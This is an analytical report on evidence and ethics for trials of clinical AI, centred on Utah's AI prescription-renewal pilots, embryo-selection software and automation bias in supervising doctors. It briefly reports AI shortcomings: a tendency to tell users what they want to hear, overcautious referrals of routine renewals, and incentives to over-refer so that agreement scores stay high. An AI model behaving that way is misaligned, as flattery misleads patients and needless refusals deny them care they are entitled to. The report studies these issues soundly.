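Usual care also changes over time. One investigator interviewed by Youssef and colleagues asked what happens when a health system already has an AI system, so that a trial compares one AI with another. If preference predictors spread before anyone tests them against families, a later trial might find that a new version improves on the old one without showing that either does better than patients' families.

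### Embryo selection

In embryo selection, a randomised trial has already followed the argument about equipoise. Afnan, Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization*, found no published randomised trials of AI for choosing embryos and only one registered. They considered it premature for clinics to use the software.

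They also thought it very difficult to tell whether equipoise existed. The answer depended on whether clinics would use the software for every choice or only for difficult ones, whether embryologists would always follow it, and which patients the published accuracy figures represented. A clinic needs to choose the best of several promising embryos, and those figures did not measure how well the software does this. One model, IVY, scored 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but most of the embryos in its data were so poor that embryologists would have discarded them anyway. Another was about 97% accurate at separating good embryos from poor ones, but its test left out the fair ones.

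Afnan and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical model that can work out only the mother's age from a picture of the embryo. The model would score well across many couples, because younger women's embryos implant more often, but it would be useless for choosing between two embryos from the same couple.

The paper therefore recommends validating the software on data from clinics that did not contribute training data before running a randomised trial. This is better than treating every gap in knowledge as equipoise. Experts may be undecided about a system only because nobody has done the cheaper tests of how it performs at its actual task.

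In 2024, Peter Illingworth and colleagues published a trial in *Nature Medicine* of 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. A deep-learning system called iDAScore chose the embryo in one arm, and embryologists chose it by appearance in the other. The rate of clinical pregnancy was 46.5% with the software and 48.2% with the embryologists. The researchers had decided in advance to call the software no worse if they could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points. They could not, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better. The software took about a tenth of the time that the embryologists did.

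The trial did not establish that the software was worse, so further trials could still meet Freedman's standard. But it made enthusiasm based on the earlier accuracy scores much harder to defend. Embryologists and software developers had a shared outcome to argue about, but the ventilator trial would not have one.

Even so, part of the remaining disagreement is about values. A clinic short of embryologists might accept a small loss in pregnancies for a large saving in time. A couple would get little from the saving unless it lowered their bill or shortened their wait. For couples with other embryos frozen, a failed transfer means a delay, while for others it may be the last attempt they can afford. Couples would therefore tolerate different losses even when given the same confidence interval.

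Afnan and colleagues raise another conflict that a pregnancy rate would not show. Male and female embryos may develop differently in their first days, so software trained to predict implantation could favour one sex without anyone intending it. Some couples would not mind, but those who wanted the sex left to chance would get a worse result by their own standards, even if the software raised their odds of pregnancy.

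### Why people object to the comparison itself

A board may also meet opposition to a trial from people who would accept either arm. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety steps during a procedure. Some participants read that he would print the steps on doctors' badges, and some that he would hang them on a poster. Others read that he would randomly assign patients to one or the other, then adopt whichever worked better. Participants often thought the comparison was less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone.

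Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 20% of people dislike only the badges and a different 20% dislike only the posters. Then 20% oppose each policy, but 40% have a reason to oppose an experiment that includes both, even though nobody objects to experiments as such.

In five studies with 1,955 participants, published in 2020, Patrick Heck and colleagues asked the same people about two policies and an experiment comparing them. People often disapproved of the experiment despite approving of both policies. The dispute over whether people are averse to experiments has continued. Nina Mazar and colleagues published *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* in 2023.

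The simpler explanation may fit value-laden trials better than it fits badges and posters. One person may think that software has no place at a deathbed, and another that it is cruel to leave a family to guess alone. Both have a rational reason to oppose the ventilator trial. A board should therefore ask people who object which arm they object to. If they would accept either arm for everybody, they object to the use of chance. Refusing the trial for that reason would not protect patients from the software, since the hospital could still switch it on for all 200.

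## Trial phases and the gradual removal of human checks

If a hospital switched the ventilator software on for all 200 patients at once, they would all be exposed to its mistakes before anyone had measured how often it made them. Drug developers avoid this by testing in phases, and developers of medical AI have a similar sequence. Utah has applied the idea to software that has been delegated the decision to renew prescriptions. Under the plan, doctors check every renewal at first and later only a sample.

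### Five steps for a drug and for an AI system

| Drug | What the step settles | AI system | What the step settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Whether the drug is safe enough to try in people | Retrospective test on old records | Whether the outputs match answers that researchers already have |
| Phase I | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises | Silent trial | Whether the software still works on live cases |
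| Phase II | Whether the drug works against the disease | Small supervised use | How staff use the outputs, and which errors occur |
| Phase III | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks in a large group | Randomised trial | Whether people do better with the software than without it |
| Phase IV | Which rare or late side effects appear | Monitoring after adoption | Whether the software keeps working as patients and clinics change |

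The ventilator software could go through all five steps. The researchers would first run it on the records of past patients who had left written instructions and compare its estimates with those instructions. Next, it would produce estimates for patients now in the unit, but nobody treating them would see the estimates. A dozen families might then see an estimate with a researcher in the room. The randomised trial of 200 patients would come fourth. Finally, any hospital that bought the software would keep recording how often families rejected its estimates.

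Three reporting guidelines cover the later steps. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to small supervised studies, and its items include how people used the system, how often they agreed with it, and what errors and harms occurred. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (both 2020) extend older checklists for the protocols and published reports of randomised trials. They cover, among other things, which version of the algorithm researchers used, how staff handled its inputs and outputs, and how researchers analysed its errors.

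A board can use these checklists to find gaps in a protocol, but they are reporting standards and do not require anyone to finish one step before starting the next. The FDA can stop a company from giving people a drug if the animal data are inadequate, whereas a hospital can often buy software after a retrospective test and go straight to monitoring. Embryo selection shows why that is risky. Software had scored impressively on old images, but the randomised trial by Illingworth and colleagues could not establish that it was no worse than embryologists.

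### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

In a Phase I drug trial, researchers raise the dose in small steps. The equivalent for a decision-making system is to raise its autonomy, meaning how much the software does before a person can stop it. A low dose of a drug often has a weaker form of the effects of a high dose, so results from the first patients help researchers predict later ones. Results at low autonomy are less informative about high autonomy, because a doctor who checks every output can correct mistakes that would reach patients once the checking stops. A good safety record under full supervision could therefore be due entirely to the supervisors, so researchers need to count the corrected errors as well as the harms.

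A supervising doctor who has approved 200 sensible recommendations in a row may read the next one less carefully. Researchers could measure this by slipping in a few recommendations they know are wrong and intercepting any that the doctor approves.

**What a silent trial leaves out.** Suppose the ventilator software runs silently for 100 patients and disagrees with the family's decision in 30 cases. If families who saw the estimate followed it in a tenth of those cases, three decisions would change, but if they followed it in four-fifths, 24 would. The silent trial cannot show how often families would follow the estimate, because none of them saw it. Nor can it show whether doctors would spend less time asking what the patient was like.

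Running a system silently can also create an ethical problem. If silent prescription-renewal software flagged a dangerous combination of drugs that the doctor had missed, the researchers could hardly keep the warning hidden to protect their data. A protocol should state in advance which outputs the researchers will reveal. That decision is easier for drug interactions, which a pharmacist can confirm, than for an estimate that Ruth would have wanted to live.

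A software company may update its product many times during a trial, whereas a drug is the same molecule in Phase III as in Phase II. If every update sent the software back to the first step, few trials would finish, and developers would have a reason to delay repairs. But patients would face a system that nobody had tested if updates never required a return to that step.

The simplest solution is to freeze the software for the length of the trial, except for urgent safety repairs. Another is to run the old and new versions on saved cases and have doctors review only the cases where the decisions differ. This works poorly for software that interviews patients, because the new version may ask different questions, and the saved cases contain only answers to the old ones. The FDA allows makers of AI that it regulates as a device to seek advance approval for a plan that specifies changes and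 the tests each must pass.

An update that widens the software's authority needs new checks even if the code barely changes. Doctors who have checked 1,000 renewals of blood pressure drugs, for example, have learned little about whether the software can safely start a new drug.

### How the Utah pilot works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, runs a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can try AI products under supervision while laws or rules that might impede them are suspended for a limited time. Under the Utah Code, sandbox agreements can include conditions such as reporting and safeguards. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The program went live in December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced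 it on January 6, 2026.

The signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out each step of a prescription renewal. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the prescription with pharmacy records in the Surescripts network, then asks the patient about the drug's effectiveness, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the renewal fits the guidelines, the software sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it refers the patient to a doctor. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood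 thinners.

Patients consent to take part and can ask for a human doctor at any point, which is more choice than the Common Rule requires. The software also renews a drug only if the patient requests it. It would ask Maria, whose cholesterol drug causes muscle pain, about side effects, and a report of serious pain should send her to a doctor. If she mentioned only a slight ache, the software might renew the drug without anyone asking whether she would accept a higher risk of a heart attack to be rid of the ache.

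Human checks fall away in three phases:

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* describes 250 checks in each class of medication, but the agreement as signed requires 250 patients in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy later changed the rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each medication group now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and that the move to phase two still needs the office's approval. The per-class figure is therefore correct only for the amended agreement.

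Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all 1,000 patients' renewals, and the state has described the phase similarly.

Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study comparing its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI and the doctors gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But the study, whose authors included both of Doctronic's founders, did not test drug renewals. An urgent-care doctor works out what is wrong with a patient today, while a renewal requires deciding whether a treatment begun months or years ago still suits them. The plan moved from this study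 to supervised use without a silent trial of renewals.

### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. A reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew, and either that doctor or a second one found renewal appropriate for 97% of them.

In a batch of 1,000 requests, these rates would mean:

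- The software recommends renewing 720.
- The first doctor agrees with 655 of these and wants more information, such as a blood test, about the other 65.
- A second doctor approves about 43 of the 65, which leaves 22 that neither doctor approves.
- The software refers 280 requests to a doctor, who considers 193 of the referrals appropriate and 87 overcautious.

Only the disputed cases went to a second doctor, so the extra review could raise the 97% figure but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 undisputed renewals and wanted more information about 5% of them, only about 622 of the 720, or 86%, would have satisfied both doctors.

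Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may well have been conscientious, but their employer needed good results to advance to the next phase. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, officials also report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another, which is a fair reason not to treat every disagreement as a mistake by the software.

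A deeper weakness of measuring agreement is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention new kidney disease and the software did not ask the right question, the doctor would approve the same bad renewal, and the results would count it as a success. An independent reviewer given the same information would have the same problem.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed cases where the software and the doctors disagreed, using a published framework for rating medical risk, and rated none above minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to fool the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence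 of benefit because it had left most measures of benefit for later phases.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where it had been overcautious. In the batch of 1,000, that would mean renewing some of the 280 cases that the current version referred. The 91% agreement rate doesn't cover those cases, because it was measured only on cases that the current version approved for renewal. If a new version correctly approved all 87 overcautious referrals but also approved 30 of the 193 appropriate ones, it would add 30 bad renewals.

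The agreement provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, but it does not require updated versions to return to phase one. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a system substantially after a customer has accepted it, with less scrutiny than the system first faced.

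### What the checks can detect

If a serious error occurs in a proportion *p* of renewals, and doctors check *n* of them, the chance that they see no error at all is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This assumes that errors are independent and that doctors recognise every one they see. Statisticians often calculate the highest *p* at which a clean record would still happen at least 5% of the time, which is about 3 divided by *n*.

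| Renewals checked | Error rate still possible after a clean record | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |

If doctors check 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000. Software that makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals would probably pass phase one without making any. It would have a 29% chance of completing the first two phases, as signed, without a serious error.

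Sampling then makes errors harder to find. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals in phase three, ten of them seriously wrong. Doctors who check a random 10% miss all ten about 35% of the time. If they check 5%, the lowest share the agreement allows, they miss all ten about 60% of the time. Even when they find one error, about nine others usually go undetected and reach patients.

A clean record is weaker evidence if reviewers miss errors. If they recognise only half of the serious errors they see, a clean record over 250 renewals is compatible with a true rate of serious errors of about 2.4%. An error caused by missing information may be impossible for any reviewer to recognise.

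The original rule would also have let many drugs reach phase two without a single check. The list has about 190 drugs, so even if all were equally common, about 51 would not appear among the first 250 renewals. Because some drugs are prescribed more often than others, even more would be missing in practice. Requiring 250 checks per medication group was an improvement. The agreement's drug list uses at least nine classes, so if the groups follow those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two. Within any one group, however, 250 checks without an error could still occur with an error rate of 1.2%.

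Drug trials have the same statistical limit, which is why rare side effects are often found only in Phase IV. But a patient with a new rash is likely to notice it and tell someone. A patient whose renewal should have prompted a kidney test may feel fine for months, and a patient who would have preferred to stop the drug may never learn that stopping was a reasonable choice.

Checking the decisions where errors are most likely would help more than checking a slightly larger random sample. Suppose six of the ten errors in 10,000 renewals fall among the 1,000 renewals of blood thinners. Doctors who review all 1,000 will see six errors, while those who review 1,000 renewals at random will see one on average. A smaller random sample is still worth keeping because it is the only way to find errors where nobody expected them.

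### The medical board's objection and the state's reply

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In its letter, the board argued that a refill is a clinical decision because someone must reassess the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

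The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. They offered to share the pilot's data with the board and consult it about future proposals. They also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, and said the board should have made its recommendation in a public meeting.

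The state's reply is convincing about phase one. A suspension then would have protected few patients, because a doctor reviewed each prescription before it went to a pharmacy. The reply does not address the board's objection to later phases, when, for most patients, the software alone would do the reassessment that the board considers essential. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

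A narrower dispute concerned medical records. In Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, the office considered whether the software should have to see a patient's full health record, which can include blood tests and diagnoses missing from pharmacy data. It compared three options:

- **Option A** would require either the record or a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician before any renewal.
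- **Option B** would make Doctronic recommend one or the other, and record the reasons of patients who declined.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

The office chose B. It argued that a strict requirement would hold the AI to a standard that ordinary care often fails to meet. Covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. The requirement would also exclude people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate are 22% of Utah's adults. But the office concedes in the memorandum that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which is all the pilot covers.

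The office rejects Option A partly because, it says, the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it weakens this argument in the same memorandum by proposing to require recent laboratory results for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinner apixaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. Those safeguards would make sense only if the list still included some of the riskier drugs.

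Other, stricter proposals would have the software ask about bleeding before renewing a blood thinner and refer anyone who reports it. They would also have Doctronic drop flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and delete terms of service that disclaimed malpractice and capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office has since removed flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

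The FDA has stayed out of the dispute, although federal law still applies because a state agreement cannot waive it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's note, reports that the agency declined to comment because it considered the matter outside its purview. The FDA's position affects ethics review as well as product safety, because if it treated the software as an investigational device, Doctronic would need an IRB's approval to test it on patients, regardless of who funded the testing.

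### Whether the pilot was research, and who reviewed it

The public record suggests that the pilot began without review by an ethics committee. The signed agreement does not require such a review, and officials did not mention one when they defended the vetting to the medical board. Doctronic may still have consulted a private board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's published procedure now involves outside clinicians, an advisory network, a working group of the medical board and, for new proposals, independent technical evaluators. Its *Call for Reviewers* (2026) seeks healthcare professionals.

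These reviewers can judge whether a drug is too risky for the list. An IRB would also have asked whether the state needed a comparison group, whether the company should evaluate its own software, and what patients understood when they agreed to take part.

Utah's own descriptions support the argument that an IRB should have been involved. Officials told the medical board that each agreement is "a controlled test". In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce promised to track adherence, safety and costs and to share the findings publicly to inform state and federal policy. The agreement fixes the number of cases in each phase and what Doctronic must measure. These features fit the Common Rule's definition of research, a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge.

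The May memorandum comes closest to an IRB's reasoning when it concludes that the value of the pilot's data probably outweighs the limited risks remaining under Option B. Unlike a doctor, a researcher can justify a risk to Maria by what other people would learn from her case, but only after a committee has also looked at the study's design, the selection of subjects and their consent.

Officials could reply that regulators collect data on whatever they permit, and that a health inspector who publishes restaurants' hygiene scores is not doing research on diners. Utah's agreements differ because they suspend rules to find out what will happen, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives gathering evidence as the main reason for them. Doctronic wants to sell a service and its patients want their medication, but the arrangement could still include research, because the Common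 Rule recognises that service programs can do so.

A better objection is that the pilot is poorly designed to produce general knowledge. It has no comparison group, and the office admits that patients who choose to use the service may differ from other patients in unknown ways. These flaws might make the pilot weak research, but it would be odd to exempt a study from review because its design is weak, since review exists partly to catch weak designs.

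The pilot therefore probably counts as research, at least in its aims. But the Common Rule applies only when a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates the work, so Utah did not necessarily break it. A state and a private company ran this pilot, and the FDA chose not to step in. Later studies may escape review too. The office plans for academic health organisations to examine decision logs with patients' identities removed, and a study of such logs generally has no human subjects under the rule.

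### The pilots that followed

Utah's next agreement, with Legion Health, covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants and sets pass marks that Doctronic's original agreement lacked. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the system to agree with doctors on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would not have met either threshold.

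A pass mark over 250 cases is still a rough test. To exceed 98% agreement, Legion's software can have at most four disagreements. If its true rate of agreement were 97%, it would pass by luck about 13% of the time, and if the true rate were 99%, it would fail about 11% of the time. The pass mark may also give the company an incentive to have the software refer every difficult patient to a doctor, which can keep the agreement rate high while helping fewer people.

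In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. They could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). August AI renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness offers assessments and physical therapy exercises. The state also plans to use outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined the wider experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

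Doctronic's first term was due to end that month. To continue, Doctronic needed a new decision from the office, which can grant up to two 12-month extensions.

The third new pilot, by Nolla Health, is the first in the state in which AI may write an initial prescription (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It treats mild acne in adults with creams and gels. At first, two doctors must approve every prescription. To move to weekly checks afterwards, the software must reach at least 95% agreement over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that should have stopped it from prescribing, such as pregnancy. In the last stage, doctors audit at least 10% of cases a month.

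These are sensible limits for a low-risk treatment. But the software decides more when it starts a drug than when it renews one, because no doctor has already discussed with the patient whether to take it. Some people with mild acne will put up with weeks of dry, peeling skin for a clearer face, and others would rather leave the acne untreated. Two doctors can agree that a gel is medically appropriate without knowing which the patient would prefer.

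## How much evidence should exist before the first trial

Utah relied largely on a study of urgent-care visits when it let Doctronic's software begin renewing prescriptions. The makers of the ventilator software could give a review board results from tests on old records and healthy volunteers. Whether that evidence is enough depends on whether it has to justify starting a trial or adopting the system.

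Before starting a trial, researchers need grounds for thinking that the system has a reasonable chance of helping and that participants will not bear too much risk. A review board that also demanded proof of benefit would block every trial, since the trial is supposed to supply that proof. A hospital does need evidence of benefit before it adopts the system, and it would be skipping the trial altogether if it bought the software because it looked promising.

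Requiring little evidence before the first trial also makes a successful trial less convincing. Suppose 100 systems enter trials that detect a useful system 80% of the time and wrongly favour a useless one 5% of the time. If 50 of the systems are useful, 40 of them succeed, along with two or three useless ones, so about 6% of the successes are false. If only ten are useful, eight succeed, along with four or five useless ones, so about 36% of the successes are false.

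### What drug developers must show before the first dose

Before a drug's first trial in people, regulators require animal tests of toxicity and dosage, but not evidence that the drug is likely to work. Kimmelman and Federico (2017) argue in *Consider drug efficacy before first-in-human trials* that independent experts should also examine evidence of efficacy. Phelan (2026) complains in *It Is Time To Require Human-Relevant Efficacy Evidence Before First-In-Human Trials* that regulators still do not ask for it.

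Kimmelman and Federico's main example is a French trial that in January 2016 left one healthy man brain-dead and four others with serious neurological complications. The 63-page brochure from the drug's developer, Bial, contained fewer than two pages of evidence that the drug had the intended effect. A summary figure left out data showing that a drug already on the market relieved pain better in animals. Bial maintains that the injuries were unpredictable and that it followed all the norms for testing in people.

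Such accidents are rare. The European Medicines Agency counted severe ones in 2 of the 3,100 first-in-human trials it had overseen since 2005. But Kimmelman and Federico hold that a drug's promise matters even in a safe trial, because only a realistic prospect of useful knowledge justifies taking people's blood and giving them an untested substance. A trial of a useless drug also uses money and volunteers that a better trial could have had.

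The documents companies send to review boards give them little basis for judging whether a treatment is promising. *Preclinical efficacy studies in investigator brochures* (Wieschowski, Chin and colleagues, 2018) examined 109 brochures submitted to three German boards for Phase I and II trials, which described 708 animal studies of efficacy. Only 4% of the descriptions mentioned randomising the animals, none mentioned blinding, and 6% reported no effect. Some of the studies may have been better than a board could tell from the brochures alone, since journal articles existed for 80 of them and 28% of those articles mentioned randomisation.

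Boards may also overrate their own work. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* surveyed 148 board chairs. Of these, 91% thought their board weighed risks and benefits very well or excellently, but more than a third did not feel "very prepared" for key parts of the task.

Kimmelman and Federico suggest three questions for judging a drug's promise. How likely is the drug to prove useful, given how similar drugs have fared? If it works, how likely were the animal results? If it does not work, how likely were those results? Bayes' rule, the formula for how far new evidence should change a belief, uses the answers to all three.

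The same questions apply to the ventilator software. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 out of 100 preference predictors would improve on relatives, and that 18 of those 20 would pass a test by correctly predicting 80% of healthy volunteers' answers. Perhaps 48 of the other 80 would also pass by always giving the most common answer. Passing would then raise the chance that the software is useful from 20% to only 27% (18 of 66). A harder test would require the software to distinguish between people who answer the same scenario differently. If the same 18 useful predictors passed it but only eight of the others did, the chance would rise to 69% (18 of 26).

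Critics object that such scrutiny could keep good drugs out of trials. Kimmelman and Federico reply that they ask for critical examination, not for strong evidence in every case. Where animals are poor models of a disease, limited evidence of promise might justify testing a relatively benign drug that would meet a great need. The ventilator software is not relatively benign, because it might contribute to an unwanted death. This weakens the case for testing it on limited evidence, even though its makers could say that they too face a great need and cannot get strong evidence, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient.

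### The case for starting early

The argument for requiring little evidence before the first trial has three premises: poor or missing decisions already harm people, supervision keeps the added risk small, and only real use can produce the evidence that matters.

Present harm is easy to show for prescriptions. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) cites estimates that about half of people with chronic conditions do not take their medication as prescribed, and links this to around 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to the renewal process. Faster renewals should not be credited with preventing 30% of those deaths, or 37,500 a year, because the 30% is a company's estimate and the people who miss a renewal may not be the ones who die.

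Alon Bergman, a senior fellow at Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute, argues that tools that help doctors work faster cannot make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors. He argues that only systems that handle some care with little or no supervision would add enough capacity. If he is right, the premises are hard to reconcile, because most of the benefit would come after doctors stop checking the systems' work.

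Relatives now misjudge patients' wishes about life support in about a third of cases. This harm leaves room for improvement, but it is not evidence that the software would improve anything.

Some problems may appear only in real use. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) cites an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on old records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it. Testing it on more old records might never have revealed the problem. Still, developers can learn a good deal before real use. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), Bressman criticises the practice of deploying first and promising to study performance later. He wants companies to measure known weaknesses beforehand, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers can also study how doctors respond to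 bad advice without involving a patient.

### Whether supervisors catch the errors

Festor and colleagues put 38 intensive care doctors, one at a time, in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses before and after reading a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones.

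Doctors would probably catch a smaller share of unsafe recommendations in ordinary use. The unsafe recommendations here were extreme overdoses or underdoses, and the doctors knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients.

Plausible mistakes in AI advice are harder to catch. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% in the other group. About 70% chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

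The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues that found a larger effect. The radiologists read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, 12 of them with wrong suggestions. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. A run of good decisions could similarly make a trial's supervisors less likely to catch a bad one.

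Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence that doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale, but it does not measure how many wrong assessments they catch.

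Doctors can also err by rejecting good advice. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argued that keeping humans in the loop may lead to worse care. Ezekiel Emanuel, who helped write the seven requirements for ethical research, co-wrote the essay. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, insisted that doctors must stay in the loop.

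The essay's case is strongest for tasks such as diagnosis, where researchers can score the doctor and the software against the same answer. Nobody can do that for Ruth. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to check, so deference may also be worse in her case. Initial scepticism may not last. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, the share of ethical dilemmas in which AI advice was the preferred option rose from 27% to 47% once its quality was evident.

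Once doctors stop checking every output, they rely on the software to refer difficult cases to them. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research more*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) compare the supervising doctor to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student appears at the office. They note that AI is much worse at admitting uncertainty than at passing medical exams.

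None of the experiments with doctors involved a patient's values. Before enrolling anyone in the trial, the ventilator researchers could test this by giving former surrogates a fictional patient's letters and a software estimate that contradicts the letters, then counting how many surrogates notice the conflict.

### Errors without a trace, and trials that are hard to stop

Those who want strong evidence before the first trial argue that supervisors come to defer to the AI system, that errors about values leave no visible trace, and that a running trial is hard to stop. Invisible errors are worse than ordinary ones because nobody can learn from them, and doctors struggle to learn even from errors they can see.

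In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had 105 doctors treat 60 fictitious patients each. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw the outcome after every patient, but they still gave the drug to 89% of those labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the rest. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, with averages of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. In another experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise it.

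The task was artificial, and the doctors knew nothing about the patients beyond the label. But they had 60 outcomes to learn from, whereas doctors in the ventilator trial would have no outcomes that showed them an estimate was wrong.

The claim that a running trial is hard to stop rests more on plausible reasoning than on data. The reasoning is that by the time problems appear, the company has spent its money, staff have changed their routines and patients rely on the service. Utah refused its medical board's request for a suspension, and Medicare's WISeR model kept running despite its early failures. But Utah later removed two drugs from its list, so officials can at least narrow a program while it runs.

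This mainly supports deciding in advance who may suspend the system, as Sullivan recommends, and on what grounds. It supports requiring more evidence before the trial when no reliable warning sign exists. A renewal trial could stop after a set number of dangerous renewals. The ventilator trial could stop if many families rejected the estimates, but that rule would miss wrong estimates that families accepted.

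### A rule for the expected loss

A board can combine these considerations in a simple rule:

expected loss = chance that the system is worse × harm if it is × share of errors not caught

Suppose the board estimates a 20% chance that the system decides worse than people do now, which would cause 10 units of harm if nobody corrected the errors. If supervisors catch 90% of the errors, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × 0.1 = 0.2 units. If they catch only half, it is 0.2 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.0 unit.

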